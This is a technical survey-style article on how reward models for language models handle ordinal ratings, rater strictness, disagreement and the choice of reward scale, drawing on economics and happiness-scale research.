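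This happens because the model fixes the size of the random error. Multiplying everything else by ten has the same effect as making the error ten times smaller, and perfectly sorted data are best explained by no error. When a pair falls in the wrong interval, the loss on that pair eventually grows in proportion to the scale, so imperfectly sorted data can have a finite solution. But a large language model can come close to sorting its training data perfectly, and in an actual run without restraint, the thresholds kept growing.

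The remedy is to add a penalty to the loss, equal to a chosen weight times the sum of the squared thresholds. This also constrains the rewards, because they have to stay between the thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 10 and found that 0.1 to 5 worked best. With a weight of 1, the thresholds settled quickly. With 0.1, they moved in sudden steps, and the team excluded model versions saved mid-step. With either weight, chosen responses in held-out data received rewards of about 0 to 2 and rejected ones about −1 to −2. The paper plots the thresholds during training but does not list their final values.

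### Do learned thresholds work better?

Afsharrad and colleagues compared learned thresholds with the three older methods in the same twelve settings, using the language models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B and the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench. One version of the ordered logit had symmetric thresholds, with the boundaries for the second response mirroring those for the first. Another version and the all-threshold method estimated all six thresholds freely. The table shows scores averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset. The last column counts how many of the twelve settings each method had the best average in.

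| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Times best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
| Loss weights | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| All-threshold, asymmetric | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |

The symmetric version did best overall, scoring highest in three of six settings on RewardBench and four of six on RM-Bench. Its lead over the next-best method is less than two points on RewardBench and one point on RM-Bench, and each result comes from a single training run.

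An experiment with damaged labels suggests how much such runs can vary. The team moved HelpSteer2 labels up or down one level at random. With 75% of labels moved, the RewardBench average fell from 84.3 to 80.8, but with all of them moved it was 84.6. More damage should not make a model better, so differences of about four points may be chance. The experiment is also weak evidence for the team's claim that the thresholds can absorb errors, because moving a label one level can turn "slightly better" into "equal" but never into "slightly worse", and the benchmarks check only the direction. When the team replaced half the labels with random ones, which often reversed the direction, the average dropped to 75.7.

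Kaufmann and colleagues used a different method and also gained little from stated grades. Their data came from MultiPref, which has four judgements per pair from 227 crowdworkers. Training on raters' reports of how strongly they preferred a response added 0.6 points on RewardBench, which is well within what chance could produce.

### Predicting the strength of a preference

Learned thresholds also let a reward model predict both the winner and the level. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this on 448 HelpSteer2 pairs kept out of training. For comparison, they froze the rewards of models trained with the three older methods and then fitted thresholds. The last row of the table shows results for a rule that always answers "equal". These are calculated from the shares and spread of the labels that Wang and colleagues report for the whole dataset.

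| Method | Average error, in levels | Exactly right | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weights, thresholds fitted afterwards | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margins, thresholds fitted afterwards | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Symmetric thresholds, trained jointly | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Always "equal" | about 1.4 | about 22% | about 55% |

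Joint training clearly beats the constant answer, though by only eight points for exact predictions. All three older methods do worse than the constant answer, which suggests a problem with the fitting. The team fitted the thresholds to the same pairs used to train the reward models, where the reward gaps were probably much larger and more accurate than on new pairs. With margins, 77.8% of the predictions on those pairs were within one level. The fitting also adjusted only the thresholds and could not rescale the rewards to suit the fixed random error. Fitting both a scale and thresholds on new pairs would be a fairer test. Without that test, the claim that joint training is essential remains unproven.

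The paper also reports that, on validation data from HelpSteer3, about 55% of predictions were exact and 85% were within one level. Wang and colleagues found that most answers in HelpSteer3 cluster around "better" in either direction. A model that got every direction right and always answered "better" would be within one level on every pair not labelled 0. A model can therefore score high on the within-one-level measure with little ability to predict how strong a preference is.

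### Are the errors really 87% smaller?

Afsharrad and colleagues measure how far ahead a reward model scores the wrong response when it prefers that response. On RewardBench, this margin averaged 3.83 for a plain Bradley–Terry model and 0.50 for the symmetric ordered logit, a reduction of 87%. They conclude that the ordered logit errs only on ambiguous pairs and with low confidence.

The comparison uses raw rewards, but the two models' rewards are on different scales. The penalty on the thresholds keeps one model's rewards small, while the plain Bradley–Terry loss has no such penalty. Dividing all of the plain model's rewards by eight would cut its mean error to 0.48 without changing any ranking.

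The largest errors suggest that the two models' scores are in different units. The largest error was about 20 for the plain model and 2.5 for the ordered logit, about five times the mean in each case, as we would expect if one set of errors were a scaled-down copy of the other. This doesn't prove that units explain the whole reduction, because distributions with different shapes can have the same ratio. To settle it, the researchers would have to divide each model's errors by its typical gap on correctly ranked pairs. The figures from Chen and colleagues allow the same calculation for ties.

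The number of errors fell from 433 to 282, or by 35%. This improvement does not depend on the unit, though it again comes from one run of each model.

### What symmetric thresholds can show

The symmetric version scored higher than the asymmetric one in ten of the twelve results. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. They had considered that raters might be more cautious about strong praise than strong criticism, for instance because of loss aversion or negativity bias.

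But "the first response is much better" and "the second response is much worse" are the same judgement. A rater who hesitates to use the strongest grade will hesitate whichever response comes first, which moves the outer thresholds away from zero by the same amount on both sides and keeps them symmetric. If a developer shows responses in random order, every pair could equally have appeared in the opposite order with the sign of its label reversed. The thresholds can then be asymmetric only if raters treat the first position differently from the second.

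HelpSteer's raters seem to have favoured one position very little. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, so even this small difference may not be a bias. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average label was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3. Davidson and Beaver's standard correction for order, proposed in 1977, adds a constant to the gap in favour of one position. For HelpSteer2, the constant would be about ln(41.6/36.5), or 0.13, if the responses in both positions were equally good. This correction needs one extra parameter, compared with three for free thresholds.

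The three extra parameters can hardly explain why the asymmetric version did worse. That version can reproduce any symmetric solution, and three more parameters should not cause much overfitting in a model with billions of parameters trained on more than 8,000 pairs. Less stable training or chance is a more likely cause.

Swapping the order of two AI responses also swaps "better" and "worse", so it follows largely from the design that the "about the same" range extends equally far in both directions. In a business survey, "up" and "down" can't be swapped by reordering the question. Symmetry is then an assumption about the economy and the people answering, and some surveys contradict it.

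Developers would learn more about their raters from the distances between thresholds on the same side. If the step from "slightly better" to "better" were twice as wide as the step from "better" to "much better", the usual codes of 1, 2 and 3 would be wrong, and random ordering could not hide the error.

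## Do all raters use the scale in the same way?

Reward models that learn thresholds use the same thresholds for every rater. Lahiri and Zhao rejected the assumption of shared thresholds for American households, but differences between people seemed to matter little in Breitung and Schmeling's study of stock market forecasters.

### Different values or different thresholds

Suppose one rater gives a response a 4 and another gives it a 2. They may value it differently, perhaps because one likes short answers and the other wants detail. Or they may agree on how good it is but disagree on how good a response must be to get a 4. If only their thresholds differ, a developer can correct the ratings and recover the quality both raters see. But there is no single quality to recover when the raters value different things, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give each rater's preferences.

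Scores for a single response can't show whether two raters disagree about its quality or just use different thresholds, but scores for several responses can. Different thresholds can make two responses tie, but only careless errors can make a rater's scores reverse the order in which that rater ranks them. If one rater scores three responses 5, 4 and 3, different thresholds could explain another rater's scores of 3, 2 and 1, but not scores of 1, 2 and 3. As with survey respondents, no model can distinguish a rater who finds everything one point worse from one whose thresholds are all one point higher, but this doesn't affect how the responses are ranked.

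Raters may also be judging different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, points out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. If raters interpret the word differently, the developer needs clearer instructions rather than a statistical correction.

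Differences in thresholds cause the most error when raters score different responses. In the next table, two raters agree about the quality of two responses to different prompts. The lenient rater's thresholds are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the strict rater's are each two points higher.

| | Latent value | Lenient rater | Strict rater | Average if both rate both | Score if lenient rates A and strict rates B |
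|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3.2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Response B | 3.7 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

If a lenient rater scores response A and a strict rater scores response B, A can score higher even though both raters think B is better. Over thousands of responses, such errors tend to cancel out if the developer assigns raters at random, but not if assignment depends on the subject. If programmers rate the answers about code and are stricter than the people who rate stories, a reward model will learn to give answers about code lower rewards.

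### What comparisons cancel

A rater's general strictness cancels out when the same rater compares two responses. If a rater shifts every latent value by *c*, the two values become r₁ + *c* and r₂ + *c*, and their difference is still r₁ − r₂. HelpSteer2's single ratings have some of this advantage too, because the same people scored both responses to a prompt.

The width of a rater's "same" band still affects the comparison, because the band applies to the difference itself. Suppose two raters see a gap of 0.8 and answer as the Rao–Kupper model describes, but one has a narrow band (λ = 0.5) and the other a wide one (λ = 2). The last two columns show the gap a Bradley–Terry model would learn from each rater's answers.

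| Band | Better | Same | Worse | Ties counted as half a win | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 57% | 21% | 21% | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Wide | 23% | 71% | 6% | 0.35 | 1.40 |

Counting ties as half a win makes the wide-band rater appear to see less than half the gap that the other rater sees, while dropping ties makes the wide-band rater appear to see a larger gap than the other rater. Grades cause a similar problem, since one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

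### Giving each rater a strictness

A standard remedy is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends for ranking language models from ordinal scores. In this model, the log-odds that a rater gives the score *k* rather than *k* − 1 are

ln(P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

where θ is the ability of the language model, δ the difficulty of the prompt, α the strictness of the rater and τₖ a threshold. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced. If one rater's α is higher by 1, the odds of moving up to each next score are 2.7 times lower. Without α, a model with a lenient judge can outrank a better model with a strict one.

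The formula moves all of a rater's thresholds by the same amount. Letting the category widths vary between raters as well requires a separate value for each threshold, or four values per rater on a five-point scale.

Either version requires raters who have scored some of the same responses or are linked through other raters. If the lenient rater scores only A and gives it a 4, and the strict rater scores only B and gives it a 3, the gap could equally mean that the raters are alike and A is better. If they also give a third response a 4 and a 2, the developer has some evidence that one is stricter. But the two might simply disagree about that response, so it takes many shared responses to show a constant difference.

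Standardising each person's ratings, by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation, does not require overlap. But Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* that it mixes up scale use with real differences. A rater who happened to receive bad responses would look strict, and standardising would raise those responses' scores to the average.

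### Anchoring vignettes

Political scientists and health researchers developed a more deliberate kind of overlap. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, with five answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". Respondents then rated several people described in short vignettes on the same scale. One of these people, Moses, lacks clean drinking water, cannot vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". Since Moses's situation is the same for every respondent, differences in how they rate him show that their thresholds differ.

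King and colleagues illustrate the correction with a simplified case in which answers are continuous and people make no errors. If *y* is a person's answer about themselves and z₁ and z₂ are the same person's answers about two vignettes, whose true levels are set at 0 and 1, the person's true level is

μ = (*y* − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

Suppose one person scores the two vignettes 20 and 60 out of 100 and herself 50, which puts her 0.75 of the way from the lower vignette to the higher. Another scores them 50 and 90 and himself 70, which puts him 0.5 of the way. He has less say than she does, even though he gave himself a higher score. With ordinal answers, a researcher can record only whether people place themselves below, level with or above each vignette. King and colleagues also built an ordered probit with thresholds that depend on respondents' characteristics, as in Zhao's model. The vignettes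 provide direct evidence of where those thresholds lie, so the estimates need not depend on the choice of formula.

They tried the method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans, who had recently voted out their ruling party. The correction reversed the ranking, and 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses.

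The anchoring vignette method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the same thresholds to rate themselves and the vignettes. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands a vignette to describe the same level of the trait being rated, apart from random error. In *Slipping Anchor*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell (2011) tested both assumptions on older people in England who had rated their cognitive and physical functioning, and rejected both. A less demanding test did not reject response consistency for cognition.

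Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, ran similar tests at eight sites in Africa and Asia. People nearly always put the vignettes in the right order, but how far apart they judged the vignettes to be varied by age, sex and education. Vignette equivalence held within some countries but not between countries, where researchers most want to use the method. The tests of response consistency are weaker because they also needed objective measures, such as walking speed, which only three sites had collected.

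Benjamin and colleagues suggest that such failures may occur because people fill in missing details of a vignette from their own lives. They therefore added visual questions, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Among 3,358 online respondents, most differences in scale use could be described by two numbers, one for how far a person shifts all answers up or down and one for how much the person stretches them. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to different kinds of question, so a correction based on circles would miss the rest.

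For AI responses, the equivalent of a vignette is a reference response that every rater scores. Response consistency is more plausible here than in health surveys, because raters are always judging text from other people or machines, never themselves. Vignette equivalence is harder to satisfy, because a rater who dislikes long answers will give a long reference response a low score, and the correction will then adjust for this preference as if it were strictness. Reference responses therefore need a quality that raters will hardly dispute, such as correct and incorrect answers to simple factual questions.

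### How much do raters of AI responses differ?

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured scale use in PRISM, a public dataset of scores from 0 to 100 that people in 75 countries gave to chatbot responses. The model for rater *j* is

score = αⱼ × reward + βⱼ + error

where the reward comes from a reward model shared by all raters. β shows how high a rater scores in general, and α shows how many points the rater gives for one unit of reward. For 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting a new score was 25.5 points with one line for everyone and 23.3 points with a line for each rater, a drop of 8.6%. Adjusting only β achieved most of this, with a drop of 7.5%, and adjusting only α achieved 0.7%. General strictness is therefore real in this dataset, but most of the error has some other cause.

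The slopes are hard to interpret. A rater who shares the reward model's preferences but uses only scores between 60 and 80 gets a low α, and so does a rater who uses the whole scale but has unusual preferences. Raj attributes the variation in slopes mainly to values, but the supporting figure only separates real differences between raters from random noise, and differences in scale use would also count as real differences.

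As expected, the correction did not change how often the model picked the preferred response (68.3%), because an upward-sloping line preserves the order of each rater's responses. It also barely reduced the error on ordinal answers. On MultiPref, Raj's formula predicted an 18% drop, but the actual drop was 0.5%.

Correcting by demographic group would not help much. In PRISM, only gender had a detectable link with β, and it explained under 2% of the variation. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) likewise found that differences in how survey respondents space the answers on a scale are mostly small and almost unrelated to the respondents' characteristics.

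In *ReactionBench* (2026), people rated the intensity of reactions to videos, and two people rating the same moment gave the same score only 57% of the time. The most lenient and the strictest rater were about half a point apart. But correcting for differences in strictness changed a moment's average score by only 0.045 points on average and never by more than 0.057, so these differences hardly mattered once several ratings were combined.

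Some apparent differences between raters arise because individual raters are inconsistent. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in a fifth of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Neither a strictness parameter nor a theory of values can explain this inconsistency.

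Inconsistent raters can also bias the averages. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower scores may come partly from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

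Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, doubt that one latent scale fits all raters. In their account, raters differ both in how severe they perceive a harm to be and in how they turn that perception into a score. They studied AI-generated images that people from 30 demographic groups had rated for harm from 0 to 4. Higher scores from the Latinx and East Asian groups were the weakest signs that trained experts would call an image unsafe. When they compared each group with the other crowd raters instead, the Black groups stood out. Which raters seem to misuse the scale therefore depends on whose judgement counts as correct. An ordered model with a common latent scale would treat a group's distinct view of harm as error.

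AI judges also use rating scales differently. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared 34 language models that rated online comments and found that models with higher scores on a general capability index tended to be more severe (correlation 0.52). In a separate test, models' severity also varied with the target of the comment, so adjusting each judge's ratings by a single number would not fully correct for severity.

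### What one reward learns when raters disagree

Asking raters to compare responses removes differences in how strictly they grade, but not differences in what they value, and most reward models don't take the rater's identity as an input. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that, when there is hidden context, a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of winning against the others.

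Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If the data did not include C, A would get the higher reward. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the developer included.

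The theorem assumes unlimited data, with every pair of responses compared equally often. Preference datasets often have only two responses per prompt, in which case the rule amounts to a majority vote on each prompt.

A majority vote ignores how much each person cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the 80% of users with high incomes each lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant, and the 20% with low incomes each gain 10. Mentioning the grant adds 1.2 units per user on average, but four out of five comparisons favour the answer that omits it, so the answer that mentions it gets a reward lower by ln 4, or 1.39. The comparisons would be the same if the low-income users gained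 only 1 unit each, in which case mentioning the grant would do harm on average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can always recover the order of responses by average value from comparisons alone. Comparisons do give the correct order when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

Squared-error training recovers the average, so ratings could succeed where comparisons fail, but only if people report their values on a common scale that is wide enough to show how much more some of them care than others. Suppose 80% of students are high-income and rate the answer 5 without the grant and 4 with it, while low-income students rate it 1 and 5. Both versions then average 4.2. The low-income students care ten times as much about the difference, but a five-point scale can't record that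 because its largest gap is only four times its smallest.

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each response a mean and a spread. The probability that a rater prefers the first response is

P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Another version estimates a probability for each of several possible values. Both versions were tested on data in which half the comparisons asked which response was more helpful and half asked which was less harmful, with no label showing which question had been asked. The estimated share of variation due to hidden context was higher for the combined data than for either half alone.

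They then tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one in 25% of cases. For the model with several possible values, the figure was 32% when they used the average of each response's distribution and 13% when they used a very low value from it. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. A large spread can be a sign that a response is contested, but it does not show why.

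Disagreement may also lead a reward model to rely on irrelevant features. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to rely on features such as text format.

### Three raters per response

If 60% of people prefer a response, three randomly chosen raters will all agree 28% of the time, and most of them will prefer the other response 35% of the time. Estimating the share with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 100 raters. A developer with three ratings per response therefore cannot tell whether opinions cluster around two different scores, or whether one low score comes from a minority view or a careless mistake. Reward models that predict the spread of ratings, like those that *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests on HelpSteer2 and other datasets, have to learn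 it mostly from ratings of similar responses.

Separating a person's opinion of a particular response from that person's random error requires the same person to rate the response more than once. Adding more raters would not solve this problem, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used datasets rarely include repeat ratings by the same person.

Strictness is easier to estimate, because it depends on how many responses each person rates. With PRISM's typical error of 23 points, a rater's average is uncertain by about 10 points after five ratings and 5 points after 20. Raj therefore pulls each rater's estimate towards the average of all raters, giving it the weight

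ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is the variance of true differences between raters and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. With this adjustment, separate lines beat a common line from five ratings per person. Without it they needed 20 just to break even. The adjustment improved predictions for 72% of raters and worsened them for 28%, and it pulls hardest on people with few ratings, who may belong to underrepresented groups.

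A developer with 1,000 raters, about as many as HelpSteer2 had, could ask all of them to score the same 20 reference responses. This would take 20,000 ratings and provide little direct information about any other response. But it would show how strict each rater is and measure the split of opinion on those 20 responses to within about two percentage points.

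## What sets the unit of the reward, and can another choice reverse a ranking?

Reference responses can show how strict each rater is, but not how much better a 5 is than a 4. Ordinal answers don't set a zero or a unit, so anyone who converts them into numbers has to get both from another source.

Economists take the zero point and the unit from official statistics, where zero means no change and the unit is one per cent. They can also use these statistics to determine which scale to average on. If two equally large firms grow by 2% and 6%, their combined output grows by 4%, so the plain average of the growth rates is correct. An average helpfulness rating can't be checked this way, because there is no combined helpfulness to compare it with.

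The unit of the reward depends on the model. In a model trained on ratings, it is one step on the rating form. In the Bradley–Terry model, the assumed noise sets the unit. The difference between two raters' errors has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81, so one unit of reward is a little over half a standard deviation. An ordered logit also assumes the size of the noise, and a penalty on the thresholds keeps its scale from growing.

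Comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward scale. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) shows that a Bradley–Terry reward model can approximate the true reward only up to an added constant. Since raters usually compare responses to the same prompt, this constant could differ between prompts. Comparing responses to different prompts would give those prompts a shared constant, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt.

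### What the unit does in training

With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, training has an exact best solution. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to response *y*, and π(y) the probability after training. Training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. β is the weight of the penalty.

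To find the best π, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r(y) and putting the result into the objective gives

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π\*(y))

The first term does not depend on π. The remaining sum is the divergence from π\*, which is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the best solution. π\* multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. Real training only approximates π\*, partly because a language model cannot adjust its answer to each prompt independently of the others.

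The zero has no effect on this solution, because adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes only Z. The unit does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the better one ends up with a probability of 73% when β is 1. Either doubling the reward or halving β raises this to 88%.

With Bradley–Terry rewards, training multiplies the odds between two responses by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. If two responses start out equally likely, 60% of raters prefer one of them, and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. Developers normally use one β for all prompts, so a unit of reward has to mean the same thing for every prompt. The Bradley–Terry model ensures this only by assuming that the noise is the same everywhere.

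Some training algorithms remove the reward model's unit. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, generates several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and in its standard form divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

| Rewards of three responses | After normalising |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 10, 20 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
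| 0, 1, 4 | −0.98, −0.39, 1.37 |
| 0, 3, 4 | −1.37, 0.39, 0.98 |

The standard deviation of the group has become the unit. Rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 would therefore have the same effect on training as rewards of 0, 10 and 20, even if the small differences were only noise. Normalising keeps the relative distances within the group. Training makes responses with positive normalised values more likely and those with negative ones less likely, so it discourages the middle response when the rewards are 0, 1 and 4, and encourages it when they are 0, 3 and 4.

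### Stretching the score or the raters' values

Changing the unit multiplies all distances by the same factor. Stretching changes some distances more than others, and its effect depends on whether it happens before or after averaging over raters.

Stretching the final score unevenly can keep the responses in the same order but change which risks are worth taking. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 4, admitting ignorance earns 2.5, and a wrong answer earns 0. Guessing has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance if the model has more than a 62.5% chance of being right. If the developer squares the rewards, they become 16, 6.25 and 0, and that threshold falls to about 39%, so the new rewards would train a model to guess more.

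Stretching each rater's latent value before averaging can reverse the order of the responses themselves. Suppose raters' values for Response C follow a normal curve with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their values for Response D have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2. C has the higher average. Now replace every value *h* with exp(*h*). For a normal distribution the average of exp(*h*) is exp(μ + σ²/2), which gives

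C: exp(1.0 + 0.5) = 4.5

D: exp(0.8 + 2) = 16.4

D now has the higher average because the exponential gives extra weight to very high values, and D has more of them. Applying the same exponential to the thresholds leaves every rater's answer unchanged. A rater who gave a 4 because the value lay between 1 and 2 still gives a 4 when it lies between 2.7 and 7.4.

Far less stretching would be enough. With exp(*ch*), the two responses tie when

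c = 2(1.0 − 0.8) / (2² − 1²) = 0.13

and D is ahead for any larger *c*. At this value, each unit of the old scale is only 14% longer than the one below it.

### The argument against happiness scales

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, use this argument against happiness research. A standard American survey asks people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", and researchers use the answers to compare the average happiness of groups. The argument has five steps.

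1. An answer shows which interval a person's happiness falls in, but not where in the interval it lies.
2. Any increasing transformation of happiness fits the answers equally well if the thresholds change with it.
3. One group is happier on average under every transformation only if, at every level of happiness, at least as large a share of that group lies above it. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.
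4. The answers alone can almost never establish this. With three categories, nobody in the happier group may choose the lowest answer and nobody in the other group may choose the highest. The happier group's share in the top category must also be at least as large as the other group's share in the middle one.
5. Assuming that happiness follows a normal curve in both groups helps only if their standard deviations are exactly equal. Otherwise some exponential stretching will reverse the averages, as it did for Responses C and D.

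In their 2018 appendix to the article, Bond and Lang apply the argument to nine well-known topics, including the effects of marriage, disability and national income on happiness. None of the data met the conditions in the fourth step. They also rejected equal standard deviations in every case, and they point out that no test could prove exact equality. They rejected the hypothesis that groups used the same thresholds wherever they could test this.

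The first three steps are hard to dispute. The main disagreement is over which transformations are plausible. Bond and Lang compare the skew they need with that of American incomes, where someone with the average income is at the 74th percentile, and argue that happiness could be just as skewed. But extra income seems to add less and less to happiness, which suggests that happiness is less skewed than income.

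### How uneven would the scale have to be?

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) raise that objection in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* They first explain that, as with the ratings of two AI responses, changing the category codes cannot reverse a result if one group has at least as many answers as the other at or above every category.

In the American survey, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell as national income rose, so whether average happiness rose or fell depends on the codes assigned to the answers. With equal spacing, average happiness fell slightly. It would have risen if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". By matching the answers to a ten-point scale in another survey, Kaiser and Vendrik estimated that the lower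 step is about 1.6 times as large. They therefore consider a reversal plausible, but no choice of codes made the rise statistically significant.

Reversing a result on a longer scale requires stretching the codes more. On a scale from 0 to 10, coding each answer as its exponential makes the step from 9 to 10 more than 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. In German data with 557,999 observations, no increasing set of codes could reverse the negative effect of unemployment on life satisfaction. Without control variables, reversing the effect of income would have required each step to be 24 times as large as the previous one, and with controls it was impossible.

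Bond and Lang's method can still reverse such results, because it also lets happiness vary within each category. Kaiser and Vendrik call these reversals speculative, since they depend on people at the extremes whose exact happiness nobody has observed.

An experiment by Bernard van Praag, which Kaiser and Vendrik describe, also measured spacing directly by asking people to place five verbal labels on a numerical scale. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average positions were 0.09 for "very bad", 0.20 for "bad", 0.47 for "not bad, not good", 0.67 for "good" and 0.87 for "very good". Kaiser and Vendrik consider this roughly linear, although the largest gap between adjacent labels is 2.4 times the smallest.

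In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur express such unevenness as a single number,

C = standard deviation of the steps / largest possible standard deviation

which is 0 for equal steps and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in the United States and Britain to position sliders to show how they had spaced the answers from 0 to 10 on a life satisfaction question. The average C was 0.17, and about 36% of people said they had meant the steps to be equal. Van Praag's labels also give 0.17.

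Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. For about 60% of the estimates, at least one set of codes could reverse the sign, but this fell to 25% when codes were limited to a C of at most 0.20. Codes within that limit reversed almost none of the papers' main results that were significant at the 5% level. The relative sizes of effects were much less robust. For example, the estimated trade-off between unemployment and income varied substantially across plausible codes.

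This defence is weaker for AI ratings. Suppose Response A has ratings of 4, 4 and 4, and Response B has 5, 5 and 1. Stretching the top step enough to put B ahead requires a C of only 0.11. Van Praag's spacing keeps A ahead, 0.67 to 0.61, because its uneven steps are near the bottom of the scale. But HelpSteer2 uses different labels, and nobody has shown that its raters space them in the same way.

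Happiness researchers often need only the direction of a difference between large groups, and a highly significant difference is unlikely to change sign. Training also depends on the relative sizes of rewards, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that results about relative size are fragile.

### Medians instead of means

Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Robust ranking of happiness outcomes*, propose comparing medians. An increasing transformation changes the middle person's value but not who is in the middle. Taking the exponential changes the medians of Responses C and D from 1.0 and 0.8 to 2.7 and 2.2, so C still ranks higher.

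A developer could apply this to ratings by training on absolute error instead of squared error, since absolute error is smallest at the median. But on a five-point scale many responses would have the same median, and the developer could not tell from the ratings alone which had the higher latent value.

The median also ignores how strongly the minority feels. Response B, with a median of 5, would beat Response A under every coding even if its third rater had found a dangerous error. Medians make the ranking of responses robust, but they do not provide a unit. Reinforcement learning averages rewards over many prompts, so it still needs distances between the medians of different responses.

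### What response times add

Response times can indicate where people lie within a category, because people should answer faster the further they are from the threshold between "unhappy" and "happy". Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, use this to test whether one group is happier than another. Suppose response time depends on distance from the threshold in the same way for everyone. Then group A is happier than group B under every transformation if, by every moment after the question appears, a larger share of A than of B has answered "happy" and a smaller share has answered "unhappy".

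Liu and Netzer tested the link between response time and distance in an online survey of about 8,000 people. After each main question, a follow-up asked respondents to refine their answer, for example from "rather happy" to "very happy" or "moderately happy". Respondents who chose the more extreme option had answered the main question faster in all 28 comparisons, and 25 of the differences were significant at the 1% level.

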